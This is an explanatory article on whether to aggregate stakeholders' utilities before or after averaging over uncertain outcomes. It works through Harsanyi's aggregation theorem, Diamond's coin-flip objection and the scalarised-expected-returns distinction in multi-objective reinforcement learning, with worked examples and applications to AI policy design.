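# Aggregating stakeholder values before or after averaging over uncertain outcomes

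## Two ways to combine people's interests under uncertainty

When a decision affects several people and its results are uncertain, an evaluator has to combine different people's interests into one judgement and average over the possible outcomes. An *ex ante* ("before the event") evaluation works out what each person can expect and then combines those expectations. An *ex post* ("after the event") evaluation combines everyone's results within each possible outcome and then averages over the outcomes. The order makes no difference if the combining rule simply adds up people's interests, but if the rule gives weight to equality, the two orders can lead to opposite recommendations on the same facts.

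Economists have long studied this problem, and people who build AI systems now face it in practice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that aligning an algorithm becomes a problem of social choice once its decisions affect more than one person, because somebody has to decide how to reconcile differing preferences. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) give the example of a health organisation that wants to train a system to decide, on a limited budget, which of its beneficiaries should get the next intervention. One scoring rule would favour older people, another would favour people on low incomes, and how engaged any of them will stay with the programme depends partly on chance.

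### Utility, lotteries and welfare functions

A *stakeholder* is a person or group whose interests the system should serve. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for one stakeholder, such as 9 for a very good outcome and 1 for a poor one. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The chance can come from a coin, the weather or other people's behaviour. A stakeholder's *expected utility* is the average of their utilities for the outcomes in a lottery, weighted by probability. An even chance of 9 or 1 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. If the chance of the good outcome rises to 90%, the expected utility rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2.

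These numbers are based on people's choices. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. The theorem does not fix the zero point or unit of each person's scale, however, so it does not by itself justify comparisons between people. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, note that a rule that adds utilities requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, while a rule that singles out the worst-off person requires comparing people's utility levels. For now, we assume that all stakeholders' utilities are on one common scale and that everyone accepts the same probabilities.

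A *welfare function*, W, turns the list of all stakeholders' utilities into one number. The sum is the utilitarian choice. The minimum depends only on the worst-off stakeholder. The product, often called Nash welfare, is a compromise between the two. Many authors write it as a sum of natural logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The table shows each rule's result for three lists of utilities for two people.

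| Welfare function | (9, 1) | (5, 5) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Product | 9 | 25 | 16 |
| Sum of logarithms | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | ln 25 ≈ 3.22 | ln 16 ≈ 2.77 |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | 4 |

These rules belong to one family, the generalised mean, which Kim, Moondra and colleagues use. It raises each utility to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, which ranks options as the sum does. As p falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. A lower p penalises unequal results more. For (9, 1), the mean is 5 at p = 1, approaches 3 as p falls towards 0, and approaches 1 as p falls without limit.

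The lists (9, 1) and (5, 5) have the same total, yet every rule in the table except the sum gives (5, 5) the higher score. A welfare function that gives a higher score to a more even spread of the same total is called *concave*. More exactly, a function is concave if its value at the average of two lists is never below the average of its values at the two lists. For example, the average of (9, 1) and (1, 9) is (5, 5). The sum of logarithms is ln 25 at (5, 5) but only ln 9 at each of the unequal lists, while the plain sum is 10 at all three. This gap is the only reason the order of combining people's interests and averaging over outcomes matters, so the order makes no difference for the plain sum.

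### Averaging first and combining first

Write u for the list of utilities and E for the average over outcomes, weighted by probability. The two orders are then:

- *Averaging first* (ex ante): compute each stakeholder's expected utility, then apply W to the list. In symbols, W(E[u]).
- *Combining first* (ex post): apply W to everyone's utilities in each outcome, then average over outcomes. In symbols, E[W(u)].

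A small example shows how the two methods differ. It is adapted from one that *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare training objectives for AI systems, with the two objectives in the original replaced by two people, Ada and Ben. A system can take one of three actions. *Favour Ada* gives Ada 9 units of utility and Ben 1. *Favour Ben* gives Ada 1 and Ben 9. *Share* gives each of them 4. Sharing is wasteful because it produces 8 units in total, while each of the other actions produces 10. The system can also randomise, for instance by flipping a fair coin to choose between *favour Ada* and *favour Ben*.

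When utilities are summed, *favour Ada* and *favour Ben* each score 10, and *share* scores 8. The coin flip also scores 10, whether one sums before or after averaging over its outcomes. Giving one person's utility more weight does not make *share* the best action, because the action that favours that person then scores highest.

Let W be the sum of logarithms, ln u₁ + ln u₂. The three plain actions involve no chance, so the order cannot affect their scores. *Favour Ada* scores ln 9 + ln 1 = ln 9, *favour Ben* scores the same, and *share* scores ln 4 + ln 4 = ln 16. The order can matter only for the coin flip, which has two possible outcomes.

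If we average first, Ada's expected utility from the coin flip is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, and Ben's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5. Applying W to (5, 5) gives ln 5 + ln 5 = ln 25, so the coin flip ranks above *share*.

If we combine people's interests before averaging over outcomes, heads produces (9, 1), which is worth ln 9 + ln 1 = ln 9, and tails produces (1, 9), which is worth ln 1 + ln 9 = ln 9. The coin flip's average is 0.5 × ln 9 + 0.5 × ln 9 = ln 9, which is lower than the value of *Share*.

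| Option | Expected utilities (Ada, Ben) | Averaging first | Combining first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Favour Ada* | (9, 1) | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| *Favour Ben* | (1, 9) | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| *Share* | (4, 4) | ln 16 ≈ 2.77 | ln 16 ≈ 2.77 |
| Fair coin between the unequal actions | (5, 5) | **ln 25 ≈ 3.22** | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 |

Both calculations use the same people, utilities, probabilities and welfare function. The coin raises each person's expected utility from 4 to 5, but it guarantees that one of them ends up with 1.

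No other way of randomising beats the fair coin when the system averages first, or *share* when it combines first. When it averages first, Ada's and Ben's expected utilities can total at most 10, and for that total the sum of their logarithms is highest at (5, 5), which the fair coin reaches. When it combines first, the score of any mixture is a weighted average of ln 9, ln 16 and ln 9, so the system does best by putting all the probability on *share*. The reversal does not require a fair coin. If the coin lands on *favour Ada* with probability p, the expected utilities are 1 + 8p and 9 − 8p, and their product exceeds 16 whenever p lies between 1/8 and 7/8. Over that range, averaging first ranks the coin above *share*, and combining first ranks it below.

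The logarithm is not essential either. If W is the minimum, the coin scores 5 when averaging first and 1 when combining first, while *share* scores 4 either way. Mongin and Pivato give an example with square roots in which both options are risky and the chance may come from the world rather than from a coin in the system. One option gives two people 9 and 81, the other gives them 25 and 64, and in each case an even chance decides who gets which amount. Each person can expect 45 from the first option and 44.5 from the second, so averaging first selects the first. Combining first adds the square roots, and whoever gets which amount, the first option totals √9 + √81 = 12 and the second √25 + √64 = 13, so it selects the second.

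The choice between the product and the sum of logarithms matters only when combining first. The two rank riskless results identically, and they also rank options identically when averaging first, because W then applies only once to each option. To see how they can disagree when combining first, compare *share* with a lottery that gives Ada and Ben 7 each or 1 each, at even odds. The lottery's average product is (49 + 1)/2 = 25, well above the 16 of *share*, but its average sum of logarithms is (ln 49 + ln 1)/2 ≈ 1.95, well below the 2.77 of *share*. Anyone who combines first therefore has to fix the exact function, since its curvature also determines how much risk to everyone at once is acceptable.

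### Where the question came from

The classic theorems of welfare economics assumed that people know what they will get. Mongin and Pivato credit John Harsanyi with opening the subject of social welfare under uncertainty in two papers, published in 1953 and 1955. The second contains a theorem that derives a weighted sum of utilities from premises that look modest. With such a sum, the order of aggregating and averaging doesn't matter. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected with an example in which a coin decides who gets a benefit, and later writers had to ask whether equality concerns people's chances or their results. By 1981 the issue was called the timing effect. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) studied how social choices depend on whether welfare is analyzed before or after uncertainty resolves.

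Public institutions use both standards. Manski (2025) observes in *What is the general Welfare?* that Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax, which is equal treatment ex post. Random tax audits, calls for jury service and the Vietnam draft lottery are examples of equal treatment ex ante only, because people have the same chance of being selected but are then treated differently.

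Computer scientists met the same choice in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, a numerical score for what it does. A *policy* is the rule, possibly randomised, that says what the system does in each situation, and its *return* is the total reward over one run. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps several scores separate, so a return is a list of numbers, and another function must combine them into one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that one could apply this function before or after taking the expectation. Its example, which has the same structure as Ada and Ben's, compares a gamble with an even chance of (3, 0) or (0, 3) to a certain (1, 1), and combines the two numbers by multiplying them. Leaving aside a scaling for time, multiplying after taking the expectation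 gives the gamble 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the certain option 1, while multiplying before gives the gamble 0 and the certain option 1.

In reinforcement learning, averaging first (the ex ante order) is called *scalarised expected returns*, or SER, and applies the function to the expected returns. Combining first (the ex post order) is called *expected scalarised returns*, or ESR, and applies the function to each run's returns before averaging. When Roijers and colleagues wrote, SER was standard and they knew of no work in their area that used ESR. Both are now established. As Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) restate in *It's a matter of timescale*, the two coincide for a linear function but can have different optimal policies for any other. In reinforcement learning, the numbers being combined often represent one user's objectives rather than different people, such as the time, cost and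 comfort of a journey in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021).

When the numbers do represent people, researchers still disagree about which order is fair. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines people's returns within each run before averaging, so that a policy that is unfair in every run but evens out on average does not count as fair. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly rejects that choice and holds that only the welfare of expected returns can guarantee fair treatment. The coin flip between Ada and Ben gives them equal chances but very unequal outcomes. Mathematics alone cannot settle which of these matters, so a designer has to decide.

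### The designer's decisions

For someone building or assessing a system that serves many people, the choice of order breaks up into smaller decisions, which are easiest to take in this sequence:

1. Whether the order matters at all, given the welfare function and the options actually available. With a weighted sum and agreed probabilities it does not.
2. Which order to adopt, or whether to adopt an objective that gives credit both for the chances Ada and Ben have and for what they end up with. The philosophical arguments bear on this, and so does the evidence on what people choose when they decide for others.
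3. Whose probabilities to use, if Ada and Ben disagree about how events are likely to go.
4. What counts as one outcome. If the system flips its coin a thousand times and the utilities add up, Ada and Ben will finish nearly level, and combining first over the whole series gives a different verdict from combining first over a single flip.
5. How to train a policy for the chosen order. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected sum of a single reward, and a concave welfare function does not fit that mould in either order.
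6. Where the order enters a system that learns its reward from human judgements, as many language models do.
7. How to test which order the finished system follows. A test that records only each person's average result cannot tell a policy that always gives Ada and Ben 5 each from one that flips the coin.

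## When the order makes no difference

A designer can find out whether the order matters by scoring every available option both ways and comparing the two rankings. This check is unnecessary for a weighted sum, W(u) = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ, because both ways always give an option the same score. The weight aᵢ sets how much a unit of stakeholder i's utility counts.

Write p(s) for the probability of outcome s and uᵢ(s) for stakeholder i's utility in it. The two scores are then:

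- Averaging first: Σᵢ aᵢ [Σₛ p(s) uᵢ(s)]
- Combining first: Σₛ p(s) [Σᵢ aᵢ uᵢ(s)]

Both expressions add up the same terms, one for each pair of a person and an outcome, so the order of addition doesn't change the total. Suppose Ada's utility counts double. The coin flip gives 2 × 9 + 1 = 19 on heads and 2 × 1 + 9 = 11 on tails, for an average of 15. Averaging each person's utility first gives 2 × 5 + 5 = 15. The two orders agree whether outcomes that are good for Ada tend to be good or bad for Ben.

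### Jensen's inequality and the size of the gap

For a concave welfare function W, averaging utilities over outcomes before aggregating them never gives a lower score than aggregating first: W(E[u]) ≥ E[W(u)]. This is Jensen's inequality. To prove it, let m be the list of expected utilities. Because W is concave, some linear function L equals W at m and lies on or above W everywhere else. The order does not matter for a linear function, so the average of L over the outcomes is L(m), which equals W(m). Since W never exceeds L, the average of W cannot exceed W(m).

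The two scores are equal if W is linear across the outcomes that can occur. If W is the minimum, this holds whenever the same person is worst off in every outcome. For example, if Ben is always worse off than Ada, both orders give Ben's expected utility.

Strictly speaking, the product is not concave, so Jensen's inequality does not apply to it. For the lottery that gives Ada and Ben 7 each or 1 each, combining first gives 25, as before, but averaging first gives 4 × 4 = 16. For two people, the combining-first score exceeds the averaging-first score by exactly the covariance of their utilities, which is positive when they win and lose together. A designer who wants the guarantee from Jensen's inequality can use the sum of logarithms or the geometric mean instead.

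The size of the gap can be estimated without listing every outcome. Close to the mean mᵢ, ln uᵢ is approximately

ln mᵢ + (uᵢ − mᵢ)/mᵢ − (uᵢ − mᵢ)²/(2mᵢ²).

Averaged over outcomes, the middle term vanishes and the last one becomes minus the variance of uᵢ divided by 2mᵢ². For the sum of logarithms, therefore:

W(E[u]) − E[W(u)] ≈ ½ Σᵢ Var(uᵢ)/mᵢ²

In the coin flip, Ada and Ben each have a mean of 5 and always land 4 away from it, so each variance is 16. Each ratio is 16/25 = 0.64, and half their sum is 0.64. The true gap is ln 25 − ln 9 ≈ 1.02.

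The estimate is too low because it keeps only the first term of a series. If a fair coin moves each of two people's utilities up or down by a fraction c of its mean, the exact gap is −ln(1 − c²) = c² + c⁴/2 + c⁶/3 + …. Here c is 0.8, and the later terms add 0.38. They are this large because the logarithm falls more steeply as utility approaches zero, and here utility can drop from its mean of 5 to 1. If c were 0.2, the estimate would be 0.040 and the true gap 0.041.

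Skewed lotteries can make the error go the other way. Someone with a 90% chance of a utility of 1 and a 10% chance of 11 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 9. The formula estimates a gap of 1.13, but the true gap is 0.45. The formula is a reasonable screen when utilities stay near their means. Otherwise, simulation is safer.

### When a gap changes the choice

A gap in score matters only if it changes the ranking of the options. When averaging first, the coin leads *share* by ln 25 − ln 16 ≈ 0.45. Combining first lowers the coin's score by 1.02 but leaves *share*'s unchanged, because sharing involves no chance, so the coin falls behind. In general, two options change places when the leader's gap exceeds the other's by more than the leader's margin. Here, even the low estimate of 0.64 is larger than the coin's lead, so a designer using it would detect the reversal. If sharing gave 3.3 each,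 however, the coin's lead would be 0.83, and a designer relying on the estimate would wrongly conclude that the ranking would not change.

Whether the order changes the choice depends largely on how strongly W penalises inequality. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), which re-examines a method for training fair policies from recorded data, uses a family of welfare functions that add up u^(1−α)/(1−α) for each utility u, or log u when α = 1. The family gives the plain sum at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α grows. When averaging first, the coin beats *share* at every α, because 5 each is better than 4 each. When combining first, the coin wins if α is below ½ and loses if α is above it. At exactly ½ they tie, since √9 + √1 = √4 + √4. A designer who chooses α = 0.3 therefore prefers the coin to *share* in either order, even though W is concave and the two orders give the coin different scores.

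The result also depends on the zero point of the utility scale. If we add 4 to every utility in the example, the coin gives one person 13 and the other 5, while sharing gives each of them 8. With the sum of logarithms, the coin now wins even if we combine the two people's utilities first, because 13 × 5 = 65 is greater than 8 × 8 = 64. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't fix the zero point, so anyone who uses logarithms needs a separate reason for the zero they choose.

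To test whether the order matters for a decision, an analyst first lists the options, including any randomised policies the system could adopt, because the three plain actions in the example show no gap until the coin flip is added. The analyst then simulates each option many times, recording every stakeholder's utility in every run, and computes both scores from the same runs to see whether they pick the same winner. The comparison is repeated with other defensible values of α and of the zero point. If the same option wins under both scores every time, the decision can be made without settling which order is right.

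### Harsanyi's theorem

A designer could also adopt a weighted sum on principle. The best-known argument for doing so is Harsanyi's theorem of 1955, called the Social Aggregation Theorem. As Mongin and Pivato state it, the theorem has three assumptions:

- Each stakeholder ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The evaluator who judges on behalf of everyone also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
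- The evaluator respects unanimity (the Pareto principle). If every stakeholder is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the evaluator. If at least one prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the evaluator prefers the first.

It follows that the evaluator's utility is a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities, plus a constant, with positive weights. The indifference half of the Pareto principle is enough to derive the weighted sum, but it allows weights of any sign. The theorem holds only if everyone uses the same probabilities.

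The proof starts by listing each stakeholder's expected utility from a lottery. If two lotteries give the same list, every stakeholder is indifferent between them, so the evaluator must be too. The evaluator's score therefore depends only on the list, and we can write it as F(list). Now suppose we choose between two lotteries at random. Each stakeholder's expected utility for this mixture is the average of their expected utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by the probability of each. The evaluator's score must average in the same way, because the evaluator also maximises expected utility. F of an average is therefore the average of the Fs, for every pair of lists and every mixing probability, so F must be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' expected utilities plus a constant.

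This rules out a bonus for equality, as the example of Ada and Ben shows. Both are indifferent between the fair coin and a new option that gives them 5 each for certain, so the evaluator must be indifferent too. For an evaluator who maximises expected utility, the coin's value is the average of the values of (9, 1) and (1, 9), so the certain (5, 5) must be worth exactly that average.

With a concave welfare function, each order breaks one of the assumptions. Someone who combines the stakeholders' values first maximises expected utility for society but violates unanimity by choosing *share* when Ada and Ben both prefer the coin. Someone who averages over the outcomes first respects unanimity but gives the coin a higher value than either of its outcomes, which no maximiser of expected utility can do.

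Conversely, if the two orders always agree, the function W that combines stakeholders' utilities must be a weighted sum. The proof is short when the averaging uses ordinary expected values. Averaging first ranks any lottery equal to a certain option that gives everyone their expected utility from that lottery. If combining first must also rank them equal, then E[W(u)] = W(E[u]) for every lottery, so W must be linear.

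*Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects* (Mongin and Pivato, 2015) uses a more general setting, treating an uncertain prospect as a table with people along one side and possible events along the other. It studies rankings that are separable by both rows and columns, and derives additive formulas without assuming expected utility. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) examines a wide class of alternatives to expected utility and finds that consistent aggregation is impossible unless the evaluator and all the individuals maximise expected utility with the same beliefs. *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) concludes that anyone who wants a welfare criterion sensitive to fairness has to choose between the two orders.

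These results concern every conceivable lottery, but a real system chooses from a short list of options. That is why the designer with α = 0.3 could prefer the coin in both orders without using a weighted sum.

Real evaluators may also respect unanimity only roughly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, allows an evaluator to go against unanimous preferences, as long as an option that everyone likes at least as much as another never scores more than ε below it. The evaluator's utility function then stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum, so small departures from unanimity keep the rule nearly linear.

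Whether ε is small depends on the range of the evaluator's scores. Suppose an evaluator combines first with the sum of logarithms and can choose any mixture of the three actions. The worst violation is preferring *share*, at 2.77, to the coin, at 2.20, so ε is about 0.58. The closest weighted sum with non-negative weights is within 0.29 of the evaluator's scores, but both its weights are zero, so it gives every option the same score, 2.48. Nascimento guarantees a non-zero weight only if ε is smaller than the range of the evaluator's scores, and here ε equals that range.

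### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. If a designer multiplies all of Ada's utilities by ten and divides her weight by ten, every ranking stays the same, so a weight has no meaning until someone fixes the unit of each person's scale. Mongin and Pivato add that the weights may not be unique even on fixed scales. If Ada and Ben have identical utilities, the designer can divide their total weight between them in any way without changing the ranking.

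Harsanyi's other argument, from 1953, does lead to equal weights. He argues that an observer with an equal chance of becoming any member of society would choose the option with the highest average utility. But the observer has to imagine having other people's preferences as well as their circumstances, and critics doubt that anyone can do this fully.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and add conditions that fix the weights. Each person's worst alternative gets a utility of 0 and their best gets 1, and the evaluator adds these utilities with equal weights. One version sets each person's scale using only the options on the current menu, and the other uses every alternative that could arise.

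They use an example from Pearce to show how much this choice can matter. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y. A fifth child dies under x and is cured under y. If x and y are the only alternatives on the scale, each of the four children scores x at 1 and y at 0, while the fifth does the reverse, so x totals 4 and y totals 1. If the scale also includes possibilities in which each of the other children dies, 1,000 toys scores almost as much as 1,001, so x still totals 4 but y totals nearly 5. Both calculations are unweighted sums, so averaging and combining can be done in either order.

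Stakeholders may also be unsure of their own utilities, which can be represented by giving each person a set of utility functions instead of a single one. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes how Danan, Gajdos and Tallon earlier extended Harsanyi's theorem to this case. Under the Pareto principle, every utility function in the evaluator's set is a weighted sum that takes one function from each person's set. The order still makes no difference for any of these sums, although the best option may differ from one sum to another.

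### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Harsanyi saw his theorem as a justification of utilitarianism, the view that the best option is the one with the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that the theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which may not measure welfare. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the problem with someone who prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500. This person's utility rises more between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. We can infer only that they like the gamble, not that the second $500 does them more good than the first. If welfare is a curved function of utility, adding up people's utilities does not give their total welfare.

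Sen accepted that an evaluator who meets the assumptions will maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, but denied that anyone has to call them welfare. Harsanyi replied that an evaluator who refused that label would be a utilitarian engaged in a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise numerical scale, so there was no independent quantity for him to confuse with utility. On this view the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". Greaves accepts a separate criticism, that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, because people's separate utility scales share no common unit.

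Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They argue that the objection shows only that these utilities might not measure welfare. Additional axioms can rule out the curved alternatives, and each set of axioms has to be judged on its merits.

Whether the order matters can depend on what the numbers in a designer's formula measure. Suppose the formula adds the square roots of Ada's and Ben's numbers, which can each be 9, 4 or 1. If these are hours of care, and Ada and Ben are each indifferent between a certain 4 hours and an even chance of 9 or 1, then their utilities for those amounts are proportional to the square roots 3, 2 and 1. The formula is then a plain sum of utilities, and the order cannot matter. If the numbers are already von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the formula applies a concave welfare function to them, and the order can matter. The code is the same in both cases, so the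 designer needs evidence of how stakeholders themselves choose under risk to tell them apart.

### Two uses of the linear route in AI

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used a weighted sum to design a policy for allocating donor hearts in the United States. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the overall results of two hypothetical allocation systems, such as one with more life years gained and another with fewer deaths on the waiting list. After an average of about 40 comparisons, an algorithm had estimated the weight each respondent gave to six objectives.

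| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate within one year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

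The researchers averaged the respondents' weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting score. Each respondent's utility is a weighted sum of the six objectives, so this score equals the respondents' average utility, and maximising it also maximises their total utility. If the same utilities also describe how respondents feel about risk, it makes no difference whether one averages over uncertain events before or after adding up the respondents' utilities.

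In a simulation using real records from April to December 2019, the trained policy achieved 95% of the score of an optimal policy with perfect foresight. The existing US policy achieved 66%, and a policy that always chose the patient predicted to gain the most life years achieved 92%. Compared with existing practice, the trained policy raised life years gained per donor from 4.53 to 10.10 and the transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients from 58.8% to 66.2%. It also increased the average distance hearts travelled from 610 to 731 miles.

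The assumption of linear utilities had a practical reason. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that when utilities are restricted only so that more of an objective is never worse, finding the best option for two people can take an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The linear model also predicted respondents' answers fairly well. It matched 75.8% of their answers to ten further questions, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call". Among the 13 respondents who explained their choices in writing, it predicted 82.3% of answers correctly, and no method based on a language model exceeded 79.2%.

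However, these checks do not show how respondents feel about risk, because every question compared two fixed sets of results rather than lotteries. The researchers also had to put everyone's weights on a common scale before averaging them, and Harsanyi's theorem does not specify how to do this. They added the respondents' utilities, not the patients'. The distribution of benefits among patients affects the score only through the transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups.

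Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, applies Harsanyi's theorem to measures instead of people. The many measures of a prediction algorithm's accuracy and fairness often conflict. For each measure, Kinney imagines an agent who cares only about that measure. If all these agents are indifferent between two lotteries over the algorithm's scores, Kinney argues, the overall evaluation should be indifferent too. The overall value must then be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which Kinney leaves to moral and political debate.

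Kinney illustrates the method with COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. On 7,212 predictions, it scored −0.459 for accuracy on the Brier scale and −0.145 for fairness, where 0 is the best possible score on both. The fairness score is the difference between Black and other defendants in how often COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending. If the utility of each measure equals its score and both have equal weight, a replacement that closed the fairness gap would be worth having as long as its Brier score fell by less than 0.145. An evaluator may instead give a measure a curved utility, for instance because improvements beyond some level matter little. The evaluator then has to compute the utility of each possible score before averaging, because the utility of the average score differs from the average utility.

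The main objection to Kinney's premise is that two lotteries can look equally good to every agent beforehand even though only one of them risks a terrible result for somebody. Kinney concedes that this has considerable force when the agents are real people, since one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. But when the agents are measures, such as fairness and accuracy, nobody is wronged if one scores badly so that the other can score well. This defence supports combining measures but not adding up Ada's and Ben's utilities.

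### The price of adding

A designer who uses a plain sum avoids the problem of order by ignoring how utility and chances are spread. The sum is the same for (9, 1) and (5, 5), and it is no lower for a system that always favours Ada than for one that flips a fair coin. Diamond objected to the second comparison, arguing that only the coin gives Ben a fair chance.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what a powerful AI should aim for, uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that this limitation is worth accepting. It holds that equality is good only because people are risk-averse, and that their utilities already reflect this. The post warns that adding a separate term for equality risks building an AI that makes a choice everyone opposes. A system that combines first can do this, choosing *share* when both Ada and Ben prefer the coin. The warning does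 not apply to averaging first with a welfare function that rises with each person's expected utility, because an option that raises everyone's expected utility always gets a higher score. Risk aversion also does not fully explain the appeal of equality. It explains why an extra hour of care is worth less to someone who already has many, but the 9 and the 1 are utilities, which already take that into account. Someone who still prefers (5, 5) to (9, 1) cares about the distribution itself, and a plain sum cannot represent that preference.

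## The case for averaging first

The best-known argument for averaging first starts from an example Peter Diamond published in 1967 against Harsanyi's weighted sum. One indivisible good has to go to either Ada or Ben. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1, and the other has 0. The evaluator can flip a fair coin to decide who gets the good or give it to Ada outright.

| Option | Heads (Ada, Ben) | Tails (Ada, Ben) | Expected utilities | Expected sum | Square roots, combining first | Square roots, averaging first |
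|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | 1 | 1 | **1.41** |
| Give it to Ada | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected sum is 1 for both options, so a utilitarian has no reason to flip the coin. Diamond thought the evaluator should flip it because that gives Ben a "fair shake".

Someone who combines first can't break the tie between flipping the coin and giving the good to Ada by replacing the sum with a more egalitarian W. If W is symmetric, meaning that swapping Ada's and Ben's utilities leaves the score unchanged, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same score w. The coin's average score is therefore ½w + ½w = w, the same as for giving the good to Ada. Mongin and Pivato show that the tie holds even without averaging, for any evaluator who treats the two people symmetrically and accepts statewise dominance, because the two options are equally good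 on heads and equally good on tails.

Averaging first compares W(½, ½) with W(1, 0). The list (½, ½) is the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any symmetric and strictly concave W scores it higher than (1, 0). This is the only one of the three methods in the table that agrees with Diamond.

### Equal claims and fair chances

When two people have equally strong claims to something that can't be divided, an equal chance is the closest available substitute for an equal share. Societies often act on this idea by holding lotteries. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii et al., 2009) lists military drafts, kidney machines, school places and public housing as examples.

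Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a version set in a family. A mother has one present and two children. She is willing to give it to either child but would rather let a random draw decide. No expected-utility maximiser can value the draw above both of its outcomes, but Machina considers her preference rational.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain such preferences by supposing that chances have diminishing marginal value, as money does. A 50% chance of the good is then worth more than half as much as the good itself, so two such chances are together worth more than one certainty. They argue that it is rational to value chances this way, but accept that it is also rational not to.

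Averaging first can also handle unequal claims. Suppose Ada's claim is twice as strong as Ben's, and W is 2 ln u₁ + ln u₂. If Ada gets the good with probability p, the score is 2 ln p + ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3. Each person's chance is then proportional to the strength of their claim. A weighted sum would give Ada the good with certainty, even if her claim were only slightly stronger.

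### Harsanyi's "great lottery of life"

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the coin is unnecessary. He argued that a "great lottery of life" had already given everyone, before birth, an equal chance of being each person. Suppose an observer has an equal chance of turning out to be Ada or Ben. If Ada gets the good, the observer's chance of having it is ½. If a coin decides, the chance is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½, which is also ½. An evaluator who accepts this reply has no reason to prefer the coin, and so gives up concave averaging-first in favor of Harsanyi's sum.

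Grant and colleagues answer that Harsanyi treats two different kinds of lottery as equivalent. "Accidents of birth" are imaginary risks that only the observer faces. "Life chances" are risks that Ada and Ben actually face. The proof of Harsanyi's theorem about the observer uses an independence condition, under which mixing two equally good lotteries into two options, one into each with the same probability, doesn't change how the options compare. Harsanyi applies this condition to both kinds of lottery and to mixtures of the two. Grant and colleagues apply it to the observer only for accidents of birth, and to each individual only for life chances. They also assume that the observer adopts Ada's preferences when imagining being Ada, and that no available lottery is better for some people without being worse for others.

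The observer's score must then have the form Σᵢ zᵢ φᵢ(Uᵢ), where zᵢ is the probability of being person i, Uᵢ is that person's expected utility and φᵢ is an increasing function. This form averages over outcomes before aggregating across people. The functions φᵢ are concave exactly when the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth, and they are straight lines, as in Harsanyi's sum, exactly when the observer is indifferent. If every φᵢ is a square root, giving the good to Ada has a score of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and tossing the coin has a score of √½ ≈ 0.71.

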